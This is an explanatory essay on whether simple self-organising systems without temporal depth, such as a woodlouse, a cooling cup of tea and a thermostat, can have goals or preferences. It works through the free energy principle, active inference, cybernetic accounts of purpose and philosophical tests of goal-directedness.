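# Can self-organising systems with no temporal depth have preferences or goals?

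## Goals, preferences and temporal depth

A self-organising system is one whose order arises from interactions among its own parts rather than from an outside controller. Cells, ant colonies and whirlpools are examples. Many such systems return to the same few conditions after a disturbance, and people readily describe them as trying to do so. The free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston began to develop in the 2000s, describes this tendency in terms of probability. According to the principle, any system that keeps returning to characteristic states behaves as if it were reducing its "surprise", a measure of how improbable its current state is for a system of its kind.

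A system can reduce surprise in the present without any reference to the future and still look purposeful. Suppose a simple animal, like a woodlouse, has only one rule: walk while the ground is dry and stop when it is damp. Wherever it starts in a garden, it will probably end up under a log. Nothing in the animal represents the log, future dampness or what walking will achieve, yet an onlooker would say that it wanted to be somewhere damp. It is an open question whether the animal wants anything.

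Friston and several of his collaborators hold that a system like this lacks temporal depth, the extent to which a system's model covers future states and the consequences of its possible actions. The imaginary woodlouse is a reactive system. Its actions depend on its present state and input, not on any prediction of their results. Whether such a system can have preferences or goals depends partly on how it works and partly on what "preference" and "goal" mean.

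### Three senses of "goal"

The weakest sense is end-directedness. A system is end-directed if it tends towards an end state from many starting points, whether or not anything represents that state. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) illustrates a closely related idea with water running down a mountainside. The height of the ground at each point is enough to predict the flow, and the water looks as though something were drawing it to the valley. The states to which a system tends to return make up its attractor. End-directedness in this sense involves no standard of success or failure, so water held back by a dam has not failed at anything.

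A trait can fail if it has a selected function, also called a proper function, which is the effect that led selection to favour past instances of the trait. *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* (Mann and Pain, 2022) explains this with the heart. Hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to survive and reproduce, which led to more hearts, so the function of hearts is to pump. A heart that stops still has that function and is failing to perform it. The standard it fails to meet comes entirely from its history, and the heart contains no representation of circulating blood. Selection need not act on genes. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the food that followed earlier presses makes pressing more likely, so those presses have the same role as ancestral hearts.

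A system has a represented goal when it represents a state that is not yet actual and acts to bring it about. Someone who walks to a shop for milk has such a goal. She can keep it while the shop is shut, and it can rest on a mistake, such as not knowing that the shop closed down last year. This is what people usually mean when they say that someone has a goal. It is also the sense that most obviously needs temporal depth, since a system can hardly represent a state as still to be achieved if its model covers only the present.

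The same behaviour can have a goal in one sense but not in another. The woodlouse is end-directed towards damp ground. If its ancestors survived because they walked when dry, its walking also has a selected function. But the rule as stated gives it no represented goal. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the animal and still disagree about whether it "has a goal", because they use the word differently. A fair amount of the dispute over simple systems is of this kind. Some of it, though, is substantive and concerns which of these properties gives a system a point of view from which things go well or badly.

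A preference is a favouring of some states over others that guides behaviour. It need not have an end point, so a person can prefer quiet rooms to noisy ones all her life without ever achieving that preference. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) distinguish preferences from goals in a similar way in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*. In their theory, an agent can plan using preferences about what it will observe, without aiming for a particular end state. To give it a goal, they specify a state of the world underlying the observations, which may be many steps away, and penalise moves that make no progress towards it. Both kinds of agent plan, so the distinction does not settle whether a system could favour some states over others without planning. If it could, a lack of temporal depth might rule out represented goals but not preferences.

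### Surprise and the boundary of a system

In the free energy principle, surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The probability comes from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. The model consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden cause before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation under each cause. A system may contain such a model, or a scientist may find it useful to describe the system as though it did.

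The term has no psychological meaning here, as Friston stresses. It labels the states that are characteristic of a system, which differ between kinds of system. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, give the example of being on dry land, which is highly surprising and soon fatal for a fish but unremarkable for a land animal. They say that even single-celled organisms "expect" their usual surroundings, though only abstractly and without consciousness, because an organism's form and internal configuration amount to a model of the place it lives in. A fish's body, for example, "expects" water in this thin sense because its gills work in water.

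Friston argues that systems that persist reduce surprise. If a thing revisits certain states again and again, those are the states it is likely to occupy, so on average it moves towards more probable states. Friston concedes that this may sound trivial, and to a large extent it is. A living creature's frequent states are also, roughly, the ones in which it can stay alive, so describing the states it is usually in also describes what it needs. This is not true of other things. Friston contrasts a drop of ink in water, which disperses within minutes and leaves nothing to measure, with a drop of oil, which keeps its size. The oil also has characteristic states, but few people would say it prefers them.

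The argument also needs a way to tell the system from its surroundings, which the Markov blanket provides. The idea comes from statistics. Mann and Pain give the example of drivers in coats, who have more accidents because people wear coats when it rains and rain causes accidents. Once someone knows that it is raining, the coat adds no information about the chance of a crash, so the rain screens off coats from accidents. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off whatever lies inside it from everything outside. Friston applies this to physical boundaries and treats a cell's membrane as the blanket around its interior. The blanket's states divide into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Mann and Pain point out that this is an idealisation for cells, because it holds only if short-range forces are the only ones that matter.

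A system has two ways to reduce a mismatch across this boundary between what its model makes probable and what its sensors register. It can change its internal states to fit the input, which the theory treats as perception, or it can act to change the input. This scheme, in which perception and action reduce the same quantity, is called active inference. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) point out that it blurs the distinction between a prediction and an intention. Suppose an agent's arm fails to move to the left. If the agent had predicted the movement, it should revise its prediction, but if it had intended the movement, it should push harder. The mathematics contains only a probability distribution that does not match what happened, and it does not determine whether the agent will revise that distribution or act to make it true. McGregor and colleagues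 propose the word "expectance" to cover both prediction and intention. Writers on active inference also use the term "prior preference" for a distribution over outcomes that are expected under the model and that the agent brings about by acting.

### Variational free energy in numbers

Surprise has a practical drawback. To calculate the probability of an observation, a system would have to add up its probability under every possible hidden cause, and *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, an account of sudden insight in active inference, notes that in most realistic cases there are far too many to sum over. The theory therefore works with variational free energy, a quantity that can never be lower than the surprise and that is easier to calculate:

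F = −log P(o) + KL[Q(s) || P(s|o)]

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state behind it, and P is the generative model. The first term, −log P(o), is the surprise. Q(s) is the system's current estimate of the hidden state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Papers in this field call this estimate a "belief", though *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* notes that the word does not have to mean a belief in the cognitive sense. P(s|o) is the posterior, the estimate that Bayes' rule would give from the model and the observation. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log[Q(s)/P(s|o)] over the hidden states, weighted by Q(s). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so F cannot be lower than the surprise.

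Both terms on the right contain something hard to compute, but F also equals the average of log[Q(s)/P(o,s)], weighted by Q(s). Besides Q(s), this form requires only the joint probability of the observation and each hidden state, which is the prior times the likelihood.

Heins's *Computing the variational free energy in categorical models* works through a case with two hidden states and two observations, which fits the woodlouse well. The ground is either damp or dry, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. The woodlouse's sensor is right 80% of the time on both damp and dry ground, and it now reads "damp".

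The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for damp ground and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for dry. They add up to P(o) = 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693, using natural logarithms. Dividing each joint probability by 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.8 for damp and 0.2 for dry. If the system keeps its initial estimate of 0.5 for each, the divergence from the posterior is 0.223 and F is 0.916. If the estimate moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.693, which equals the surprise. Heins also minimises F with a standard optimisation method, which reaches the same result in about forty small steps.

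Perception can do no more than this. In Heins's example action could not help either, because both readings have probability 0.5 and are equally surprising. Action can help if the sensor stays the same but the model gives damp ground a prior probability of 0.9, as suits an animal that lives in damp places. A "damp" reading then has probability 0.74 and surprise 0.30, while a "dry" reading has probability 0.26 and surprise 1.35. If the sensor reads "dry" and the estimate is still at the prior, F is 1.47. Revising the estimate can lower F to 1.35 but no further. To lower it more, the woodlouse needs a different reading, which it gets by walking until the sensor reads "damp". F can then drop to 0.30.

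The rule "walk while dry" achieves this without any calculation of where the walk will lead. The 0.9 in the prior records where animals of this kind are usually found, but it also works like a liking for damp ground. The formula is the same under either reading, so it cannot show on its own that the animal prefers anything.

### What temporal depth adds

Every quantity in that example belongs to the present observation. Friston argued in 2018 that a system cannot infer the consequences of its actions unless it embodies a model of the future, because those consequences come after the actions. He says that such a model has "temporal thickness", another name for temporal depth, and that this gives action a purpose. (He also ties it to consciousness, which is a separate claim.) Temporal depth comes in degrees. *Conscious active inference I* describes it as both the length of time and the number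 of possible trajectories that an agent can consider, so an agent may consider one path far into the future or many paths over a short period.

When the woodlouse is on dry ground with a log to its left and a gravel path to its right, its free energy is 1.35 whichever way it is about to turn, because it has received only one reading. Present free energy therefore cannot rank the two directions. To rank them, a system must predict what it would sense after each turn and score each prediction. Expected free energy scores a possible course of action by the observations that the model predicts it would bring.

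How much a system loses by lacking such scores depends on its surroundings. *What is value* points out that an agent which minimises surprise at each time point also minimises its long-term average surprise. This helps explain why a system confined to the present can look far-sighted over its lifetime. But minimising surprise at every time point is hard, because the least surprising step now may leave only bad steps later. If the log dries out every summer and another log, across ten metres of gravel, stays damp all year, the rule "stop when damp" keeps the woodlouse where it is until the damp has gone. An animal that compared the two futures could put up with crossing the gravel now to reach the log that stays damp.

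Writers often conflate memory of the past, prediction of the next input and comparison of alternative futures. A system has memory, in a minimal sense, if its present state carries a trace of its past. A woodlouse that walked faster the longer it had been dry would have this kind of memory, but it would be no better at predicting anything. Predicting the next input requires a model that runs slightly ahead of the sensors, but it does not require options, just as a weather forecaster can predict tomorrow's rain without being able to change it. A body can also prepare for an event without comparing alternative futures, as when insulin rises at the smell of food. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation allostasis, and *Embodied cognition and circular causality* contrasts it with regulation that only corrects a disturbance afterwards.

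Comparing alternative futures is the most demanding part of temporal depth. Friston describes it as a system's capacity to simulate several futures under different actions and select the action with the least surprising outcome. Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for systems that can detach themselves from the present in this way, which excludes those that only adapt, however flexibly. Friston adds that a model able to plan will also cover the past, because the present moment has to fall somewhere within the stretch of time that the model covers. That may be right, but the reverse doesn't follow, because a model can retain a trace of the past or predict its next input without representing the consequences of possible actions.

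One borderline case is the agent that McGregor and colleagues built in simulation. It lives on a ring of cells where the concentration of a chemical varies. It has a sensor with two readings and a motor with two directions, and it chooses a direction using a model of how each move would change its position. It looks only one step ahead, which is about as little temporal depth as a system can have, but more than the woodlouse has.

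### The main answers

One of several views is that a system needs temporal depth to have preferences or goals. Friston argues that natural selection does not look ahead, because it works in the here and now among competing organisms, and he attributes purpose to systems that can model the consequences of their actions. Friston and colleagues (2023) class a thermostat as merely reactive and reserve the term "intended goal" for agents that work backward from an end state to the present.

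In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, argued that a system is purposive if it uses feedback to correct its deviations from a target, whether or not it looks ahead.

Others look for what makes an outcome matter to the system itself, without mentioning foresight. One version appeals to self-maintenance, on the grounds that a system that must keep acting to continue existing has a stake in how its actions turn out. Another appeals to a history of selection, which sets a standard of success that the system can fail to meet. Mann and Pain connect selection to Friston's mathematics by arguing that any system that persists through active inference thereby has a proper function.

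The remaining answer is that goals depend on how an observer describes a system. McGregor and colleagues remark that the equations of their simulation describe one physical system coupled to another and contain nothing agent-like, and that the theorist attributes beliefs and aims to part of it. Corcoran and colleagues leave open whether the whole free energy principle might be a useful way of describing and predicting behaviour, comparable to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer ascribes beliefs and desires to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. The same doubt would then apply to temporal depth, since a planner and a set of well-chosen reflexes can produce the same behaviour for as long as anyone watches.

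## A cooling cup of tea: settling into a state

Hot tea left on a table cools to room temperature, and it would reach that temperature from almost any starting temperature. The tea has an attractor but no sensors, ancestors or needs, so it is a good test of what an attractor contributes on its own.

To a good approximation, tea loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. If x is its temperature, m the temperature of the room and k the rate of cooling, then

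dx/dt = −k(x − m)

which has the solution x(t) = m + (x₀ − m)e^(−kt), where x₀ is the starting temperature. Take tea at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, with a rate of 0.05 per minute. It starts 60 degrees warmer than the room and cools at 3 degrees a minute. After 20 minutes the gap has shrunk to 37% of its original size, or 22 degrees, so the tea is at about 42 °C and cools at only 1.1 degrees a minute. After an hour it is at 23 °C. Iced tea at 5 °C obeys the same equation and warms to 14.5 °C in its first 20 minutes.

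The tea is therefore end-directed, but the end belongs to the room as much as to the tea, because m is the room temperature. If someone turns the heating up to 25 °C, the tea settles at 25 °C instead.

### Noise, and descent on surprise

No real cup of tea cools quite so smoothly. Draughts and currents in the liquid push its temperature up and down a little, and a second term in the equation represents them:

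dx = −k(x − m)dt + √(2D) dW

Over a short time dt, the first term, called the drift, moves the temperature towards m as before. In the second term, dW is a random step from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and D sets the strength of the noise. The temperature of tea that obeys this equation keeps fluctuating around 20 °C and never settles at exactly that value.

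To find out how far it wanders, imagine a huge number of identical cups, and let p(x) be the density of cups at temperature x. The drift carries cups towards m, which gives a flow of −k(x − m)p. The random steps carry them from crowded temperatures to sparse ones, which gives a flow of −D dp/dx. In the long run the two flows cancel at every temperature:

−k(x − m)p − D dp/dx = 0

Dividing by p gives d(log p)/dx = −k(x − m)/D, and integrating gives

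p(x) ∝ exp[−k(x − m)²/2D]

This is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance D/k. Stronger noise widens it and faster cooling narrows it. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding formula for linear systems with any number of variables at equilibrium, and with one variable it reduces to D/k.

The surprise of a temperature is −log p, which is k(x − m)²/2D plus a constant. Plotted against temperature it forms a valley with its lowest point at m. The slope of the valley is k(x − m)/D, so

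−k(x − m) = −D × d(surprise)/dx

The left-hand side is the tea's drift. The drift is therefore exactly a descent on surprise, at a speed proportional to the slope. If D is 0.002 square degrees per minute, the variance is 0.04 and the settled tea spends about two thirds of its time within 0.2 degrees of room temperature. Measured from the bottom of the valley, the surprise of the fresh tea is 45,000, and 20 minutes later it is about 6,090. Once the tea has settled, its surprise averages 0.5, because the noise keeps pushing it up the sides and the drift keeps bringing it back. (Temperature varies continuously, so p is a density, and only differences in surprise matter.)

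The tea does "minimise surprise", but the derivation used the law of cooling to calculate p, so it was bound to recover that law from the slope of log p. The same would happen with any other one-variable system that has constant noise and a settled distribution with no net flow. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological". It compares the principle to that of least action in physics, which gives everything needed to simulate the path of a ball but does not explain how to throw one. It adds that the principle, as a mathematical statement, cannot be false, though a claim that it applies to some class of real things could be. If any system with a settled distribution minimises surprise, the fact that the tea does so is not evidence that it wants to be at 20 °C.

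### Oil, ink and the second law

Friston's drop of oil resembles the settled tea, while his drop of ink is more like the equation with k set to zero. Without drift, the random steps accumulate, so the variance of each molecule's position grows as 2Dt and the ink never gathers again where it started. Friston says that systems without an attracting set of states "dissipate, disperse, decay or die".

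But the sides of the cup limit how far the ink can spread, so it eventually tints all the water evenly. If someone adds another drop, the water becomes evenly tinted again. The cup of inky water has a characteristic state, even though the drop of ink has none. So whether something counts as keeping its characteristic states depends partly on what an observer chooses to measure.

Friston also writes that processes which keep their surprise low resist the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of disorder to increase, and are, in short, living. The tea is a counterexample. It reduces its surprise by cooling, a textbook example of the second law, and its surprise stays low because it has reached equilibrium with the room. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the theory mainly concerns systems out of equilibrium, whose statistics stay the same while energy keeps passing between them and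 their surroundings. That restriction excludes the cold tea, but only by adding a requirement about energy.

### Which systems does the principle cover?

The mathematics is harder for systems with several variables, where the drift can include a circulating part called solenoidal flow. This flow runs along contours of equal surprise, like water swirling round a basin. In such systems we can also ask whether the states inside a Markov blanket carry information about those outside. In 2013 Friston argued that any system with a Markov blanket and a settled long-run distribution will look as if its internal states are inferring what lies outside the blanket.

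Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, reconstructed this argument step by step and found that it fails in general. One problem is that different papers define a Markov blanket differently. Some require that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other, while others require them to be statistically independent given the state of the boundary. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy either definition without the other. They also gave a counterexample to the argument's central lemma, which says that the internal and active states always move downhill on a free energy that depends on the "beliefs" attributed to the internal states. Extra conditions can repair some of the steps. But under the conditions in one later version, the sensory states cannot affect the internal states directly and the active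 states cannot affect the outside directly, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the terms "sensory" and "active" still fit.

In a reply with two co-authors, Friston accepted several of these points. He agreed that neither definition implies the other and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both, conceding that early versions had not made this explicit. He held that the counterexamples fall outside this scope, and gave a mercury thermometer as one example of a system within it. The room's temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is sensory, the mercury's volume is active and the height of the column is internal. Someone who knows the volume learns nothing more about the height from the room's temperature. Friston says the thermometer can be described either as responding to heat or as inferring how warm the room is. Even if both descriptions are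 legitimate, it would be odd to conclude that the thermometer wants to know how warm the room is.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the theory's requirements on noisy linear systems whose parts affect each other only weakly. They found that a Markov blanket and the required absence of solenoidal flow across it occur together only in a narrow range of cases, where the parts influence each other symmetrically. Organisms rarely have this symmetry. An eye, for instance, responds to the sun without affecting it. Tea, cup and air that exchange heat at equilibrium do have this symmetry, so in this respect a cup of tea fits the theory better than many living things.

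Their other criticism applies even to systems that meet the requirements. The free energy gradient describes the average direction of movement over all the occasions when the boundary is in a given state. This average ignores how the system reached that state, which often affects what it does next. In one of their examples, a two-variable system spirals towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. They draw an analogy with evolution. Even if a population's behaviour on average maximises the number of genes it passes on, this would hardly help anyone predict what one animal will do.

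Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) responded to Aguilera and colleagues' handling of the theory's notation and minima in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. Even *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), whose main text presents the theory in its best light, acknowledges substantial difficulties that people in the field are still debating.

Biehl and colleagues dispute the attempt to show that agents that minimise expected free energy emerge from the physics of anything with a boundary. They say their critique does not affect models that assume such an agent from the start. A person who plans may still be well described by active inference, even if a whirlpool or a cell is not.

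### Mayr's five meanings, and milk in the tea

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished five meanings of "teleological", and the cooling tea is an example of what he called a teleomatic process. In such processes, inanimate things reach an end state through universal laws such as gravity or the second law of thermodynamics. Teleonomic processes follow a genetic or man-made program, as when a bird sets off on its autumn migration. Mayr also included adapted features such as the heart, which owe their apparent purpose to natural selection, and deliberate behaviour, as when some lionesses in a pride attack their prey directly while others cut off its escape. The last meaning is cosmic teleology, the idea that nature as a whole tends towards perfection. Mayr thought that research on evolution had found no sign of this.

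In 2024 a group of writers who support the free energy principle proposed to separate kinds of goal-directedness by temporal depth. They contrast the cooling tea with a person who adds milk to it. Both the cooling and the adding of milk bring the temperature down, and both can be described as reducing free energy. To explain the cooling, however, nobody has to suppose that the cup has expectations about what its actions will lead to. The person expects to scald her tongue if she drinks now, and she expects milk to prevent this. She might also take a cautious sip to find out how hot the tea is. On this proposal, expected free energy covers both considerations, because it is the cost she expects from an action minus the information she expects to gain. (She is what the theory calls a "strange" particle, a system whose model includes its own actions as causes.)

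Suppose she likes her tea at 60 °C and has 200 ml of it at 80 °C. By the cooling law, she would have to wait a little over eight minutes. She could instead add about 73 ml of milk at 5 °C and drink it at once, but the tea would be weak. She can choose between these options without knowing any physics, but she needs some idea of how each would turn out, including the one she rejects, which never happens. The tea's temperature follows one cooling curve and is unaffected by any other.

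The proposal reserves "genuine" agency for people and other animals that can anticipate the results of their actions, and it groups evolution with the tea. Its supporters regard the tea's end-directedness as real but more rudimentary. They present this as a development of Mayr's ideas, but the two classifications sort cases differently. Mayr's categories largely concern where an apparent purpose comes from, while temporal depth concerns what a system's model covers. A bird that flies south when the days shorten may have no estimate of what winter would be like if it stayed. Mayr would still say that it acts purposefully, because it has a program, but its departure would then have no more temporal depth than the cooling of the tea.

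### Is planning "non-Markovian"?

The proposal also describes the difference mathematically, but less convincingly. A process is Markovian if its present state contains everything about its past that matters to its future. (This property is distinct from a Markov blanket, which separates inside from outside.) The tea in the cooling equation is Markovian, because two cups at 42 °C in the same room will cool in the same way, however hot they were an hour ago. According to the proposal, a planner's behaviour is non-Markovian because the planner considers what different actions would bring about.

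But the milk drinker's expectations are in her brain now. Her next movement depends on more than the position of her hand and the temperature of the tea, but if her "state" also includes her memories, beliefs and half-formed plans, her next movement depends on her present state just as the tea's next temperature does. Similarly, a chess program may compare thousands of lines of play, yet its next step follows from what is in its memory at that moment. Supporters of the proposal rely on the same point when they deny that planning involves backward causation, since they hold that present beliefs about the future, rather than the future itself, affect behaviour.

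Behaviour can also be non-Markovian without any planning. Suppose two thick mugs both contain tea at 60 °C, but one was just poured and its sides are still cold, while the other has been standing for ten minutes and its sides are hot. The freshly poured tea will cool faster over the next minute because its mug is still absorbing heat. An observer who recorded only the tea's temperature could therefore predict the next reading better by using earlier readings as well as the present one. This record is non-Markovian because the mug acts as a simple memory.

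So the Markov property does not distinguish planners from other systems. The proposal's other criterion, whether a system chooses between possible actions by representing their results, does not depend on that property. An experimenter can test for it by changing only the representation. If someone tells the person that the milk in the jug is hot, she will probably not add it to her tea, even though the tea is as hot as before. The tea has no beliefs about milk to change, so the same experiment cannot be done on it.

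### From "often occupied" to "preferred"

Even without foresight, the tea might have preferences. In Friston's thin sense, it "expects" to be at room temperature. Prior preferences are expectations too, so it may seem that a system prefers the states it occupies most often.

Chronic illness is a counterexample to the idea that a system favours the states it is usually in. Suppose a woman has back pain on nine days out of ten. If those frequencies fix the probabilities, a day with pain has a surprise of 0.11 and a day without it has a surprise of 2.30. If she favoured her usual states, she would favour being in pain, yet she tries one treatment after another. Insomniacs and prisoners also spend much of their time in states they would like to leave, and many of the things people want most happen to them once or never.

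One could reply that the relevant frequencies are those of the kind, not the individual. Most people are free of back pain most of the time, so the pain is surprising for a human being even if it is normal for the patient. This reply handles the patient's case, but it fails in general. In many species of frog, predators eat most of the tadpoles. Being eaten is typical for these tadpoles, but nobody thinks they prefer it.

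The problem is worse over longer periods, because every animal is alive for a limited time and dead forever after. Over a long enough period, its most probable state is death. A theorist can conclude that animals are characteristically alive only by leaving out the time after they die. That may be sensible, but it assumes the distinction between living and dying that the frequencies were supposed to explain. The tea requires a similar choice, since it is characteristically at room temperature only until it evaporates.

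### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle raises the same issue. If organisms act to minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark room and stay there, where nothing unexpected happens? The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond minimising surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that surprise is always relative to a model, and that models differ between species and between individuals.

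*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states the reply formally. In information theory, entropy is the long-run average of surprise. The article distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states in themselves, H[S], from their average surprise under the agent's own model, H[S|m]. Suppose an animal has a sensor that reads either "light" or "dark", and its model gives "light" a probability of 0.9. In a dark room the sensor always reads "dark", so H[S] is zero. But under the animal's model, each of those readings has a probability of 0.1 and a surprise of 2.30, for as long as the animal stays. If it leaves and the sensor reads "light", its surprise falls to 0.11.

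A planner can use the same prior to evaluate a dark room before entering it, because its expected free energy includes its prior preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls this an elegant solution, and notes that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. The woodlouse settles in a similarly dark place, under its log.

The reply works, but it depends entirely on the model giving "light" a probability of 0.9. If that probability had been 0.1, the same equations would have kept the animal in the dark. Both animals minimise surprise, so only their different priors can explain why one favours the light and the other the dark. In this theory, whatever content a preference has comes from the priors, so it matters where the priors come from.

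According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, natural selection can supply innate priors, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, and learning can shape others. In a simulation, the programmer may write them in. The tea's "prior" is instead just the distribution that follows from the rate of cooling, the temperature of the room and the strength of the noise, and it changes whenever they do. If someone turns the heating up to 25 °C, the new temperature has a surprise of about 310 under the old distribution. The tea still warms up and does nothing to return to 20 °C, because its long-run distribution now centres on 25 °C. By contrast, years of back pain have changed what usually happens to the patient, but she still acts to bring about days without it.

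## A thermostat: correcting error in the present

A cup of tea settles at the temperature of the room, whereas a thermostat keeps a room near a temperature chosen on a dial, called the set point. In a simple mechanical thermostat, the sensor is a metal coil that bends as the temperature changes. Turning the dial adjusts the set point by changing how far the coil must bend before it closes a switch. The difference between the sensor's reading and the set point is the error. When the room is too cold, the switch closes and the heater comes on. As the room warms, the coil bends back and the switch opens. Engineers call this negative feedback because the heater's output affects the sensor that controls it, in the direction that reduces the error.

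Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the room cools by the same law as the tea, at a rate of 0.01 per minute. At 20 °C the room loses 0.15 degrees a minute. The heater adds 0.4 degrees a minute while it is on, so a thermostat set to 20 °C runs it about 37.5% of the time. Then someone opens a window, and heat escapes twice as fast, at 0.3 degrees a minute. The heater now runs 75% of the time, and the temperature still hovers around 20 °C.

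A heater with no thermostat could also hold the room at 20 °C while the window was shut, by supplying a steady 0.15 degrees a minute. If a draught from the hall briefly cooled the room, the temperature would drift back to 20 °C. But with the window open, the room would cool to 12.5 °C and stay there. Like the tea, that room has an attractor that moves when conditions change. The thermostat holds the temperature steady by changing how much heat it supplies, though only within limits. If opening a second window tripled the original rate of heat loss, the heater would run continuously and the room would settle at about 18.3 °C.

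Nothing in the thermostat represents the window. It would respond the same way to snow on the roof or a door left ajar, and only after the temperature had begun to fall. A controller that used weather forecasts could start heating earlier. The thermostat also corrects only what its sensor registers. If someone stands a hot lamp next to the coil, the heater stays off while the room gets cold. An onlooker could equally well say that the thermostat is mistaken about the room, or that it only ever controlled the temperature of its own coil and is still doing so as far as it can.

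### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable in science by connecting it to feedback. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, not by the object's internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with a target. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though someone designed the clock for a purpose, because its hands do not move towards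 any particular final condition. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does behave purposefully. Signals from the ship correct its course, and its behaviour at each moment depends on how far off target it is at that moment.

In a feedback loop, the present error causes the correction, so this account needs no influence from the future. People had long distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to require such influence, as if this evening's warm room switched on the heater this afternoon. Because this account avoids that problem, Rosenblueth and colleagues regard purpose as compatible with determinism. They use "teleological" to mean "controlled by negative feedback".

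In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow treat prediction as a refinement of purpose, not a requirement for it. They count both an amoeba and a cat chasing a mouse as purposeful. The cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, but the amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, and they knew of no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A thermostat belongs with the amoeba in this scheme because it acts on feedback without predicting anything. Even the cat need not have much temporal depth, since it can extrapolate one path without comparing several ways of chasing the mouse.

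Feedback does explain some failures of purposeful behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings from side to side, more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that tracks a moving light swings in a similar way if it overcorrects, because each overshoot produces a larger error in the other direction and then a larger correction. Because of this resemblance, they suggested that the cerebellum regulates feedback in purposeful movement.

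Fast movements fit this account less well. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for signals from its eye to alter the movement, so there is no feedback during the strike, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues classify it as purposeful. They accommodate it by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time", and the frog receives those before it strikes. Purpose then no longer requires the kind of feedback a thermostat uses.

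It is also doubtful that feedback is sufficient for purpose. The main reason Rosenblueth and colleagues give for taking purpose seriously is human voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth but does not choose the individual muscle movements. This may well be true of people, but the torpedo counts as purposeful because it behaves similarly. The definition requires only that its behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this is vague.

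### Nagel's tests and the marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour more exactly. He relied on two features, which Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Bedau's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. After a long drink the kidneys remove water faster, and after heavy sweating the muscles release more water into the blood.

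The two tests do exclude some processes, such as the knee-jerk reflex. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) recounts how Nagel used this reflex against Ernst Mayr's view that a program makes a process goal-directed. The reflex has a program of sorts, but no persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the body does not raise it another way.

A thermostat passes both tests, since the room can start hot or cold and the heater makes up for an open window. A marble in a bowl also passes, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the sides and rolls back after a nudge. Bedau says nobody would think this system genuinely goal-directed, and Nagel himself conceded that a similar point holds for nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

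Even a system with no sensor or dial can, within limits, hold its temperature steady when its surroundings change, as the thermostat does when a window is opened. A bucket of well-stirred ice and water stays at 0 °C in a cold room and in a hot one. When the room gets warmer, the ice melts faster and absorbs the extra heat, until the ice is gone. The bucket differs in this way from the marble, whose resting place moves when the bowl is tilted, and from the tea, whose final temperature depends on the room's. If keeping a temperature constant in changing surroundings were enough for a goal, the bucket would have one.

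Bedau considers several conditions that might exclude equilibrium systems from having goals. Requiring at least two independent variables rules out an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces rules that out too, but allows a steel pendulum above a magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated rules out the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood. Requiring complexity doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a complex pendulum, whose rubber band stretches and shrinks with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

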